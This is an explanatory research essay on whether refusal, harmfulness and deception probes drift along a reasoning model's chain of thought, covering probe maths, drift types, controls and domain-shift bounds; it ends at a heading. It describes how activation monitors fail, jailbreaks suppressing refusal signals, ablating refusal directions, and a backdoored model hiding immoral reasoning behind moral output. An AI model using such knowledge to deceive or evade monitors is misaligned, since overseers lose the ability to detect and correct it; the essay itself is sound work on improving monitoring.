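# Do linear safety directions drift as a reasoning model generates its chain of thought?

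## Directions, probes and the parts of a reasoning model's output

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, called internal activations, and uses them to compute each next word. For some behaviours that matter to safety, such as refusing a dangerous request or deceiving a user, researchers have found that a single direction in the activations carries much of the relevant information. A model tends to refuse when its activations lie far along a refusal direction, and to comply when they lie on the other side. A program can monitor the model by measuring how far each activation extends along such a direction. Researchers can also use the direction to control the model, since pushing the activations along it often changes what the model does.

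Researchers extract most of these directions from a model's activations at the end of the user's prompt or in a short answer. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought hundreds or thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) long before its final answer. Researchers disagree about whether a direction found at the end of the prompt still separates the same things later in the reasoning, and whether pushing along it still has the same effect. "Drift" here means a change in either of these.

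The question matters in practice because developers already rely on such monitors. Google has put activation-based misuse monitors into user-facing versions of Gemini, and *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that existing designs had difficulty with the shift from short to long inputs. More recent work, such as *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), aims at monitors that run during generation. The obvious alternative, reading the chain of thought, is becoming less reliable. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute, reports that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening.

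### The residual stream and directions in it

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector for every token position. This vector is the residual stream, and Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, describes it as a shared channel that every layer reads from and adds to. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at position $i$ on its way into layer $l$. The layer makes two additions:

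$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

The attention term brings in information from positions 1 to $i$. The MLP term is a small neural network that works on position $i$ alone. The vector at position $i$ therefore depends on every token up to $i$ and none after it, so the word "the" has a different activation each time it occurs in a text.

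A direction is a unit vector in this space. The commonest way to find one is the difference in means, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, applied to refusal. They ran a model on a set of harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations of each set, and subtracted:

$$r_i^{(l)} = \mu_i^{(l)} - \nu_i^{(l)}, \qquad \hat{r}_i^{(l)} = \frac{r_i^{(l)}}{\lVert r_i^{(l)} \rVert},$$

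where $\mu$ is the harmful average and $\nu$ the harmless one. Suppose the residual stream had only two numbers in it (real models have hundreds or thousands), with harmful instructions averaging $(4, 3)$ and harmless ones $(1, -1)$. The difference-in-means vector is then $(3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$.

The researcher chooses both the layer $l$ and the position $i$ in $r_i^{(l)}$. The layer gets most of the attention, perhaps because chat models had only a handful of plausible positions. Researchers usually pick the one layer where the classes separate best, which Henry describes as taking a snapshot of a longer process.

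### Scoring an activation

The projection of an activation $x$ onto a direction is the dot product $\hat{r} \cdot x$. In the toy example, a new activation $(2, 1)$ has projection $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 1 = 2$. The harmful average projects to 4.8 and the harmless average to $-0.2$, so the new activation falls just on the harmless side of a threshold halfway between them, at 2.3.

A linear probe does the same thing with weights that it learns from labelled examples. The logistic version outputs a probability,

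$$p(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}},$$

and training adjusts the weights $w$ and the offset $b$ while the language model itself stays frozen. With $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $b = -2.3$ the activation $(2, 1)$ gets a probability of about 0.43. Learned weights can differ from the difference in means, since training can tilt $w$ away from axes along which activations vary a lot for unrelated reasons. In practice the gap may be small. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, compared a difference in means with a direction optimised to rank harmful prompts above benign ones, in 12 models of 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters, and found them about 9 degrees apart on average.

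A probe that performs well is evidence that the information is accessible in the activations, but as *Refusal Before Decoding* (2026) points out, it does not show that the model uses that information.

The usual measure of a probe is AUROC, the chance that it scores a random positive example above a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-} \sum_{i \in +} \sum_{j \in -} \mathbf{1}\,[\,s_i > s_j\,],$$

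with ties counting one half. If two harmful prompts score 4 and 1 and two harmless ones score 2 and 0, three of the four pairs are in the right order and the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. Only the order of the scores enters the formula, whereas a working monitor needs a threshold, and usually one that raises very few false alarms. Llorente-Saguer's two directions had nearly the same AUROC, 0.975 and 0.982. At a threshold that flagged 1% of benign prompts, though, the first caught 71% of the harmful prompts and the second 80%. A safety classifier with 9 billion parameters scored a respectable-looking 0.94 on the same test set and caught 30%.

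To compare two directions with each other, rather than test either on data, researchers use cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

The directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, 0.6)$ have cosine 0.96, while $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$ are perpendicular and have cosine 0. In a space of several thousand dimensions, two random vectors are almost always close to perpendicular. Their cosine typically has a magnitude of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.1 is low but still higher than expected by chance.

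It is tempting to treat a low cosine as proof that one direction could not do the other's job. That inference fails. Llorente-Saguer took one harm direction from the words of the prompt and another from the last template token after it, at the same layer, in four small chat models. The two lay about 73 degrees apart, a cosine of roughly 0.3. Yet each still reached an AUROC between 0.91 and 0.99 on the other's activations. A direction with cosine 0.3 to the difference in means still captures 30% of the distance between the two class averages, and this is plenty if the activations scatter little along it. (The comparison is not purely one of positions. The direction from the words came from taking the largest value of each coordinate over all the words, a composite that no single token carries.)

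### Changing what the model does

Steering adds a multiple of the vector to the activations while the model runs:

$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

In the toy example, $\alpha = 1$ moves $(2, 1)$ to $(5, 5)$ and raises its projection from 2 to 7. A negative $\alpha$ moves the point in the opposite direction. In an example from Arditi and colleagues, a chat model refuses to give the health benefits of yoga after they add the refusal vector.

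Directional ablation removes the component along the direction instead:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r} \cdot x).$$

In this example, ablation changes $(2, 1)$ to $(0.8, -0.6)$, whose projection onto the direction is 0. Steering shifts every activation by the same amount, so it preserves the differences between prompts. Ablation removes any information along the direction because it gives every activation the same projection.

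Arditi and colleagues applied both operations at all token positions, including those of the answer as the model generated it, but they took the vector from a single position at the end of the prompt. The standard method therefore assumes that the direction means the same thing at later positions, though in chat models these covered only a short answer.

### One run, position by position

A chat template is the fixed wrapping that software puts around a user's message before the model processes it. Its closing part typically consists of a marker that ends the user's turn, a line break and a label that opens the assistant's turn. In a reasoning model, a run then goes through these stretches of text:

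| Stretch | Where the text comes from | Where researchers take activations |
|---|---|---|
| User's message | the user | the last token of the instruction, or all of its words |
| End-of-prompt tokens | the chat template | one of the last few tokens, the usual source of refusal directions |
| Chain of thought | the model | single tokens, or an average over all of them |
| End-of-thinking tokens | fixed markers that close the reasoning | the last of them |
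| Answer | the model | single tokens, or an average |

In *Beyond a Single Direction*, Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026) extracted one refusal vector at the end of the prompt and another at the end of thinking.

Up to the last end-of-prompt token, where the second stretch ends, the activations depend only on the prompt, so ten runs of the same model on the same prompt produce the same activations. In the third stretch, the model picks tokens, normally with some randomness, and feeds each one back in as input, so the activations diverge between runs. A direction taken from the end of the prompt therefore comes from activations that the model's own writing could not have influenced, while every activation in the chain of thought reflects both the prompt and what the model has written so far.

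This hardly matters for refusal in a chat model without a chain of thought. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) explain in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* that the first token such a model generates is already the start of its reply ("Sorry" or "Sure"), so whether it refuses has to be determined by the end of the prompt. In a reasoning model, this could be determined by then, at any point in the reasoning, or in the transition to the answer.

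### The single refusal direction of 2024

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues looked for a refusal direction at the end of the prompt in 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters. In each model, ablating one direction largely stopped the model from refusing harmful instructions, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They computed a candidate vector for each layer and each end-of-prompt token and kept the one that worked best. The best position varied even among those few tokens. It was the last token for nine models and the second-last or fifth-last for the other four.

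They presented this as an existence proof, not as the best way to extract such a direction, and their evidence comes from chat models. Yamaguchi and colleagues and Yang and colleagues have since found that refusal is less cleanly linear in reasoning models. The existence proof also left open what the direction represents. The model was about to refuse the harmful instructions but not the harmless ones, so the difference in means between the two groups mixes harmfulness with refusal.

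### Harmfulness and refusal, a few tokens apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished how models represent harmfulness from how they represent refusal. They began by observing that chat models refused far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the instruction were deleted. The model has already processed the whole request by the last instruction token, and the template tokens add no information about it, so much of the refusal apparently forms at the template tokens.

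Zhao and colleagues compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last template token after it. At each position they located two clusters, one for harmful instructions that the model refused and one for harmless instructions that it accepted. Harmfulness and refusal go together in these clusters, so the model's mistakes, harmful instructions it accepted and harmless ones it refused, are more informative. At the last token of the instruction, the mistakes grouped by harmfulness, so an accepted harmful instruction was closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last template token, they grouped by whether the model had refused, so the same instruction was closer to the accepted harmless ones. Zhao and colleagues also checked neighbouring positions and found the harmfulness pattern only at the last token of the instruction.

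Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so this effect does not distinguish them. Zhao and colleagues report a cosine of only around 0.1 between the two in Llama 2, which suggests that they differ, but for the reasons above a low cosine is weak evidence. Reply inversion is a more telling test. In the prompt, a user wants to make a cake, and the model must answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Normally the model answers "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changes the answer to "Certainly", as if making a cake were dangerous, while adding the refusal direction leaves it at "No".

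A reader of the LessWrong version of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected that "No" answers the question rather than refusing it. That seems right, and it limits what the cake example can show, because a direction that merely favours negative-sounding words would also leave "No" in place. The bomb version of the test also supports the objection. The model normally answers "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction changes this to "No", which taken literally would mean that making a bomb is harmless. The authors replied that "refusal direction" is mainly a functional name for something that brings out refusal words regardless of context. On that account, the harmfulness and refusal directions do differ, but the refusal direction is shallower than its name suggests.

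The choice of position matters for monitoring because some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals) suppress the refusal signal but leave much of the harmfulness signal in place. Zhao and colleagues built a detector on the harmfulness signal. In Qwen2, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion-style jailbreaks, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a dedicated safety classifier.

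A direction measured at the last token of an instruction may reflect punctuation as well as harmfulness. The harmful prompts in one popular dataset all end with a full stop, while the harmless prompts in another mostly do not, so Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation to stop a direction from picking up on it. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026), the token that ended the instruction explained the projections onto the harm direction in 71 of 75 training runs. Punctuation would not easily explain the reply-inversion result, where the harmfulness direction changes an answer about harm, but it could well inflate how cleanly harmful and harmless prompts separate at the last token.

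Harm and refusal directions are also largely distinct in OpenAI's GPT-OSS, a reasoning model. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) finds that a harm direction from the instruction token separates harmful from harmless requests by about five standard deviations and has a cosine similarity of 0.16 with the refusal direction further downstream.

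## Six things that "drift" can mean

Suppose a researcher trains a refusal probe on activations at the end of the prompt, then runs it along a chain of thought, and its scores fall after a few hundred tokens. The model may no longer be going to refuse, in which case the probe is working. Or the model may still be going to refuse, but its activations have changed so that the probe no longer detects this.

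Some notation helps to keep the possibilities apart. Let $u$ be a direction and $\theta$ a threshold, both from position $s$. At a later position $t$, let $\mu_t^+$ and $\mu_t^-$ be the average activations of the two classes, for instance runs that are heading for a refusal and runs that are heading for compliance. Along $u$, the classes have a gap and a midpoint:

$$g_t = u \cdot (\mu_t^+ - \mu_t^-), \qquad m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\, u \cdot (\mu_t^+ + \mu_t^-).$$

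Let $\sigma_t$ be the typical scatter of scores within a class. "Drift" can then mean any of these:

1. Change of decision. A run crosses from one class to the other, so its score moves from one class average towards the other. The gap, midpoint and scatter stay as they were.
2. Fading. The classes lie closer together relative to their scatter, along $u$ and along every other direction too.
3. Offset shift. Both classes move together along $u$, so $m_t$ leaves the threshold $\theta$ behind while $g_t/\sigma_t$ holds steady.
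4. Rotation. $g_t/\sigma_t$ falls along $u$, but some other direction now separates the classes about as well as $u$ once did.
5. Reversal. $g_t$ is negative and still large relative to the scatter, so high scores now mark the opposite class.
6. Loss of control. $u$ separates the classes as well as ever, but adding it to the activations at $t$ changes behaviour no more than adding a random vector of the same length.

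If the model changes its decision, a probe's scores can fall even when the probe has no fault. This is easy to report as drift because a faulty probe can produce the same plot of falling scores.

A small Sudoku model is a clear example of both a changing state and an offset shift. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) trained an 8-layer transformer on written-out solutions, then trained 243 linear probes, each for a question such as "is there a 7 in the third row?". They trained the probes at the token that closes the list of clues and applied them, unchanged, at every later step of the solution. The right answers change as the model fills in the board, but in the middle layers the probes' AUROC stayed at 1.0 to the end. The model's record of the board was therefore changing along fixed directions.

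Accuracy on the same probes fell steadily towards zero, although Kniazev and Fijalkow used a harsh standard, counting a prediction as correct only if it was right for all 27 rows, columns and boxes. They attribute the fall to the probes' thresholds, which were learned on a sparse board, whereas on a nearly full board almost every answer is yes. This change in proportions can't fully explain the fall, because a threshold that perfectly separates two groups still separates them however many members each group has. The scores within the groups must have moved as well.

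### Directions that detect but do not steer

Loss of control needs separate evidence because probing cannot reveal it. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked a 2-billion-parameter chat model questions about real and invented things, such as the capital of "Norlandia". A linear probe at the last prompt token separated the two perfectly from layer 5 onwards, and so did the difference in means. Adding the difference-in-means vector made the model fabricate more, when it should have made the model more willing to admit ignorance.

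The opposite mismatch also occurs. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, found that steering vectors for deception in Llama-3.1-70B worked best when taken from the last prompt token, even though probes at that token could barely detect whether the model was about to deceive without being told to.

Both experiments show that how well a direction detects a behaviour can differ from how well it controls it, but neither followed one direction along a chain of thought, so they don't establish that this difference develops as the model writes. A test of that would have to distinguish the position a steering vector comes from and the position where the researcher adds it. Luikham varied the source and added the vector at all tokens, as Arditi and colleagues had done for refusal. To find a loss of control, a researcher would have to hold the vector fixed and add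 it only from token 50 onwards, then only from token 500, and so on. The effect will probably decline somewhat even if the model still uses the direction, because by token 500 the model may have written its decision down, and every later token can draw on that text. The test also needs random vectors for comparison, because in Luikham's experiment they turned 35% of fabricated responses honest on average.

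### Training at every position and testing at every position

A single probe applied along the chain can't distinguish fading from rotation, because its AUROC drops towards 0.5 in both cases. *Characterizing the dynamics of mental representations* (King and Dehaene, 2014) describes a method for recordings of brain activity that can distinguish them. The researcher trains a separate classifier at each moment, tests each one at every moment, and enters the results in a table with a row for each training time and a column for each testing time.

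Training a probe at each of ten positions in a chain of thought and testing each probe at all ten would give a ten-by-ten grid of AUROC values. The diagonal values, where the training and testing positions are the same, show whether a linear probe can separate the classes at that position. The other values show whether a probe trained at one position also works at another.

King and Dehaene illustrate why the diagonal is not enough. Listeners heard a repeated sound followed by either the same sound or a different one, and classifiers could distinguish the two cases from about 100 to 400 milliseconds after the final sound. But each classifier worked for only a small part of that period, so the signal was continuously available while the pattern that carried it kept changing. According to the criterion in *The Human Brain Encodes a Chronicle of Visual Events*, a study of visual perception,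 the pattern has changed between two moments if each moment's decoder works at that moment but fails at the other.

The six cases produce these patterns:

| Case | New probe at the later position | Earlier probe moved to the later position | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change of decision | high AUROC, if labels follow the current decision | high AUROC with the same labels | single runs cross from one class's scores to the other's |
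| Fading | AUROC falls | AUROC falls | no direction separates the classes well |
| Offset shift | high AUROC | high AUROC, but many errors at the old threshold | both class averages move the same way |
| Rotation | high AUROC | AUROC near 0.5 | low cosine between the two probes' directions |
| Reversal | high AUROC | AUROC well below 0.5 | negative cosine |
| Loss of control | high AUROC | high AUROC | steering does no better than a random vector |

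Real tables will be harder to interpret, because a partial rotation gives an intermediate AUROC and can occur together with an offset shift. In King and Dehaene's simulations, a classifier trained on a strong signal and tested on a weak one did better than a classifier trained on the weak signal and tested on the strong one. Higher values on one side of the table's diagonal therefore suggest a change in signal strength, such as fading.

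Values well below 0.5 mean that the probe ranks the classes backwards, so it has still found a strong signal, but with the wrong sign. King and Dehaene list several brain studies with such reversals and leave the cause open. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured such reversals in language models in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*.

A failed transfer is hard to interpret without the diagonal, where probes are trained and tested at the same position. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) trained probes for answer correctness at a token appended for the purpose, then applied them at the end of the text without that token. The transfer worked in Gemma-2-2b, was near chance in Llama-3.2-3b, and was not significant for any probe in Qwen-2.5-3b. In Llama, the direction might have rotated between the two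 positions, or the signal might be largely absent at the end of the text. Training a probe there would distinguish these explanations.

A probe's direction can also rotate because the noise has changed. *The representational dynamics of task and object processing in humans* notes that a probe's failure to transfer implies a different representational format only if the noise is stable. If activations start to vary a lot along $u$ for reasons unrelated to refusal, an old probe fails and a new one tilts away from the noise, even though the difference between the class averages still points the same way. This is as bad for a monitor as any other rotation, but the distinction matters more to someone who wants to know whether the model has started to represent refusal differently.

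### Three hard cases

If a model decides to refuse only at token 300, a good refusal probe should give low scores before that token and high scores after it. But if the researcher labels the whole run "refusal" because it ends in one, the probe appears to fail for the first 300 tokens. A new probe trained at token 100 would also fail on those labels, unless something in the prompt already revealed the outcome. The table would then show probes failing at early positions and working at later ones because there was no decision to detect early on.

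The label for the model's current decision has to come from somewhere other than the probe. Otherwise, any bad score could be explained by saying that the model changed its decision. One way to get an independent label is to cut the chain at a given token, let the model continue from there many times, and count the refusals. Different runs will also decide at different tokens. In King and Dehaene's simulations, this kind of variation blurs the table in both directions, so a researcher who lines up runs by token number could mistake a sudden change for a gradual one. Lining them up by the moment of decision would avoid this.

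A model that quotes a harmful request while planning to decline it is harder, because two labels that usually agree now differ. The words are about something harmful, and the model is not about to help. A harmfulness probe that gives the quotation a high score is correct about the words, and it becomes a false alarm only if someone uses it to predict compliance. (Zhao and colleagues' separation of harmfulness from refusal at the end of the prompt suggests that the two can need different probes.)

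A refusal probe's score might dip over the quoted words, since an activation depends heavily on the token at its own position. If continuations from the middle of the quotation still end in refusal, the decision hasn't changed. If scores dip by the same amount in runs that quote the same request and then comply, this is an offset shift and only the threshold needs adjusting. If the scores of the refusing and complying runs overlap, it is fading or rotation, and training a new probe on the quoted tokens shows which.

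If a model plans a lie and then does some arithmetic, a deception probe may score high during the planning and low during the arithmetic. The low score is correct if the label is "this sentence is deceptive", because the arithmetic is honest. But if the label is "this run will end in a lie", it still applies during the arithmetic, and the signal has faded or rotated. A transformer doesn't need to represent the plan at every token, because attention can retrieve it from earlier positions when the model writes the answer. The probe might therefore work during the planning, fail during the arithmetic and work again at the answer. King and Dehaene call this pattern reactivation, and it shows up as high values far from the diagonal. A monitor that used only the latest few tokens would miss the lie during the arithmetic.

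The closest experiment to this is in *Ulterior Motives*. Ramjee (2026) trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 model to reason in a series of vectors instead of words, and planted a backdoor in it. One trigger made the model's reasoning immoral but left its output moral. Adding a second trigger made the output immoral too, in 88% of cases. At each of six reasoning vectors, Ramjee trained a probe to separate runs with both triggers from runs with only the second, then tested whether it could separate runs with only the first trigger from runs with none. Both groups in that test gave moral outputs, so the probe had to detect the hidden reasoning. The probes' AUROC fell from 0.951 at the first vector to 0.651 at the sixth.

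This looks like fading, and plots of example runs support that reading. The runs with hidden immoral reasoning began near the openly immoral runs and converged on the harmless ones. But the evidence is not conclusive. The probes were transferred between pairs of conditions, not between positions, and they still scored 0.943 at the sixth vector on the pair they were trained on. By then the hidden reasoning may have differed from harmless reasoning along another direction, which a probe trained on those two conditions would have found. The model is also tiny, and its fault was planted deliberately.

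### Moving activations and moving directions

It is tempting to measure drift more directly, by asking how far the activations themselves have moved. Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, separates this from the question of whether a direction has moved. Nabi compared two versions of one model, but the definitions carry over to two positions $s$ and $t$:

$$\text{direction stability} = \cos(\hat{u}_s, \hat{u}_t), \qquad \text{representation drift} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\big[\cos(x_s, x_t)\big].$$

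Here $\hat{u}_s$ and $\hat{u}_t$ are directions estimated separately at each position, and the average is over matched activations. Only direction stability depends on the class labels.

Either can change without the other. Adding the same large vector to every activation at $t$ causes a lot of representation drift but doesn't change the difference between the class averages. Conversely, if the part of the activation that distinguishes the classes is a small fraction of its length, that part can change direction completely while the activations as a whole hardly move.

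Nabi measured a 0.6-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning, at the last prompt token, using a contrast between reasoning problems and factual questions. These measurements don't directly test drift across positions in a chain of thought. The direction's cosine similarity between the two versions averaged 0.453 across layers, and representation drift reached 0.511 at the last layer. New probes still had an AUROC of 1.00 after reinforcement learning. Nabi concludes that the measures of direction and representation drift agree. They broadly do, but they vary differently across layers. The direction changed most around layer 15 and less in later layers, while the activations' drift kept growing up to the last layer.

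A cosine of 0.453 also doesn't show whether the old direction would have worked on the retrained model, because Nabi scored each direction only on its own version of the model. Anyone who wants to reuse a probe most needs that missing score, the off-diagonal entry. Representation drift is even less useful for comparing positions in a chain. The tokens there are different words in different contexts, so their activations will differ a good deal whatever happens to refusal or deception.

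### Controls

Several ordinary mistakes produce the same numbers as a rotation. Labels that don't hold at the position under test are the most serious. Others come from changing something besides the position:

- The layer should stay the same. Kniazev and Fijalkow's probes from layers 1 to 3 failed at every later layer, with no change of position at all. For steering, *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that the layers with the cleanest representation of a concept were not the ones where intervening had the most effect. Luikham's probes and steering vectors also came from different layers, which may account for some of the mismatch between them.
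- The contrast should stay the same. Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine of only about 0.5 over the same response tokens. A comparison of an instructed direction from the prompt with a spontaneous one from the response would count that difference as drift. The contrast can also change unnoticed, since only long chains have a token 2,000, and the runs that get that far may be unusual.
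- The method should stay the same. Galeone and colleagues built two detectors of invented names in different ways, both close to perfect, and their cosine was 0.11.
- Length and wording should match between the classes. In Nabi's first dataset, prompt length alone separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.994. After matching for length it managed 0.66, but a classifier that used only word frequencies still reached 0.991. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports probes that separated three kinds of reasoning perfectly, and the format of the tasks explained all of it.

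Wording is a particular confound in a chain of thought, because once a model has written "I should decline", a probe can score well by detecting those words. If that probe fails to transfer to earlier positions, the failure reflects a difference in wording.

Every entry in the table, including those off the diagonal, also needs held-out data. Splitting the data by prompt is safest, because tokens from one chain resemble each other. King and Dehaene prefer AUROC to accuracy for the table, since a shifted classifier can put every example in the same class. AUROC is suitable when looking for a rotation, but it does not detect offset shifts, so a study of a working monitor should also report accuracy at the original threshold.

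Interpreting a cosine between two directions requires a ceiling and a floor to compare it with. Two estimates of the same direction from limited data will have a cosine below 1 because of sampling error. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models weigh missed diagnoses against false alarms, divides the patients into two halves, finds the direction in each, and uses the cosine between the two directions as the ceiling. If that ceiling is 0.5, a cosine of 0.45 between two positions is little evidence that the direction has rotated. The ceiling has to be measured at both positions, because if the signal has weakened at one, the direction estimated there will be noisy and have a low cosine with any other direction. The cosine between positions should also come from half-sized samples, with different prompts in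 each, so that it is comparable to the ceiling.

The floor is the cosine expected between unrelated directions. For random vectors in $d$ dimensions, its typical size is about $1/\sqrt{d}$, or 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B. Real activations vary far more along some axes than others, so unrelated directions from real data can have larger cosines. Shuffling the class labels and recomputing the direction gives a more realistic floor.

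## What domain-shift theory predicts for a probe moved along the chain

Domain adaptation is the standard machine learning problem of using a classifier on data unlike its training data. The training data come from a source domain and the new data from a target domain. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a spam filter that is trained on current users' mail and then has to work for a new user. For a probe moved along the chain, the source domain is the activations at the end of the prompt, and the target domain is the activations in some stretch of the chain of thought.

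### The bound

Write $\varepsilon_S(h)$ for the fraction of prompt activations that a probe $h$ misclassifies at its threshold, and $\varepsilon_T(h)$ for the same fraction in the chain. With unlimited data, Ben-David and colleagues' bound holds for every linear probe:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

The last term is the error of the best single probe for both domains, added over the two:

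$$\lambda = \min_{h'} \big[\varepsilon_S(h') + \varepsilon_T(h')\big].$$

The middle term is half a divergence, which measures how differently two probes can behave in the two domains:

$$d(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,\,h'} \Big| \Pr_{S}\big[h(x) \ne h'(x)\big] - \Pr_{T}\big[h(x) \ne h'(x)\big] \Big|.$$

Half the divergence ranges from 0, if every pair of probes disagrees equally often on prompt and reasoning activations, to 1, if some pair always agrees on prompt activations and always disagrees on reasoning activations.

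To prove the bound, let $h^*$ be the best joint probe. Wherever $h$ is wrong in the chain, either $h^*$ is also wrong or the two probes disagree. By the definition of $d$, they disagree at most $\tfrac{1}{2}d$ more often in the chain than at the prompt. At the prompt, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong, which happens at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*)$ of the time. Adding these terms gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of $h^*$'s errors at the prompt and in the chain.

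### Estimating the terms from activations

Held-out prompts are enough to measure the source error, but measuring $\lambda$ requires labelled activations from the chain. As Ben-David and colleagues point out, anyone with enough labelled target data would not need to adapt a source classifier. In their own experiment on product reviews, they assumed $\lambda$ was negligible because words of praise mean much the same for books as for kitchenware. It is disputed whether the representation of refusal or deception is similarly consistent across a chain of thought.

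The divergence needs no labels, but finding the worst pair of linear probes is computationally intractable. Ben-David and colleagues use a substitute. They label every source example 0 and every target example 1, then train a linear classifier to tell the two domains apart. If its average error is $e$, the estimate is

$$\hat d = 2(1 - 2e).$$

A classifier that performs at chance has $e = 0.5$ and gives an estimated divergence of 0, and a perfect one gives 2. The estimate is a lower bound on the true divergence.

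### Why the bound says little about a chain of thought

A bound on the probe's error is uninformative above 0.5, the error of a coin flip. The divergence term, which is half the estimated divergence, reaches 0.5 on its own when the domain classifier has an error of 25%. A linear classifier should do far better at telling prompt activations from reasoning activations, because the end-of-prompt activations come from a few fixed template tokens and the reasoning activations come from ordinary words. At an error of 1%, the divergence term is 0.98.

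Sample size makes matters worse. With $m$ unlabelled activations from each domain, the bound gains another term,

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2D \log(2m) + \log(2/\delta)}{m}},$$

where $\delta$ is the chance that the bound fails and $D$ measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. For linear probes $D$ is one more than the number of dimensions. In a residual stream with 8,192 dimensions, this term only drops below 1 at about 4 million activations per domain. The theorem also assumes independent samples, which tokens from the same chain are not.

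The probe can still work even when the bound is large. Suppose every activation in the chain is a prompt activation plus the same long vector, perpendicular to the probe's direction. A domain classifier would separate chain activations from prompt activations perfectly, and the bound would exceed 1, but the probe's scores would not change. The bound is so large because the divergence covers every pair of linear probes, including ones that detect only where in the text an activation came from. Other bounds have a similar problem. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) lists the source error and a divergence between the unlabelled domains among the terms that such bounds apparently must contain.

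Real representations can behave like this example. *Beyond Separability* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2022) studied image models trained by contrastive learning, which pulls the representations of related images together. A linear classifier trained on one domain could predict classes accurately in another, even when the two domains' representations were far apart. The paper proves that this can happen when images of the same class in different domains (photo dogs and cartoon dogs) are more closely related than images of different classes in different domains (photo dogs and cartoon cats). Language models aren't trained on that objective, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly, but it shows that distance between domains is a poor reason to expect a probe to fail.

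The divergence may still be useful for ranking shifts by how much error they cause. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) trained probes for concepts such as "striped" on an image model's activations, using four sets of pictures, and tested each probe on every set. The estimated divergence had a correlation above 0.9 with the actual error. Ben-David and colleagues similarly found more errors between more distant kinds of product, even though for books and DVDs the distance alone was well above one half. But if a classifier can tell the prompt from both token 100 and token 1,000 almost perfectly, both estimates are close to 2 and can't be used to rank the two positions. Comparing two stretches of reasoning might be more informative.

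### A good joint probe is not enough

When $\lambda$ is large, no single linear probe works in both places, so a probe trained on the prompt alone cannot be expected to. Even when $\lambda$ is small, training on the prompt alone may not find the probe that works in both places, so the prompt probe isn't necessarily safe to use.

Suppose each activation consists of two numbers, the first tracking alarming words and the second whether the model is going to refuse. At the end of the prompt the two are correlated, so requests the model will refuse average $(5, 2)$ and the others average $(-5, -2)$. In the chain, the model writes out dangerous details when it complies and mostly doesn't when it refuses, so refusing runs now average $(-1, 2)$ and complying runs average $(1, -2)$. Let the noise be 0.5 in every direction.

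A probe that uses only the second number makes about 3 errors in 100,000, whether at the prompt or in the chain, so $\lambda$ is almost 0. But the difference in means at the prompt points along $(5, 2)$. Its dot product with the average refusing run in the chain is $-5 + 4 = -1$, and with the average complying run it is $+1$. A probe along this direction therefore ranks the two groups backwards in the chain and misclassifies 64% of the activations there.

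The bound still holds, because these two probes almost always agree at the prompt but disagree on 64% of the chain, which makes half the divergence at least about 0.64. The harmless long vector also produced a large divergence, so the bound can't distinguish a shift that ruins the probe from one that doesn't affect it.

HaoChen and colleagues draw the same distinction with breeds of dogs and cats. If the representations of Brittanys, bulldogs, Persians and tabbies form four separate clusters, some linear classifier can separate any group from the rest. But the arrangement of the clusters determines whether a boundary trained on Brittanys and Persians also separates bulldogs from tabbies.

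### Different inputs, or inputs with a different meaning

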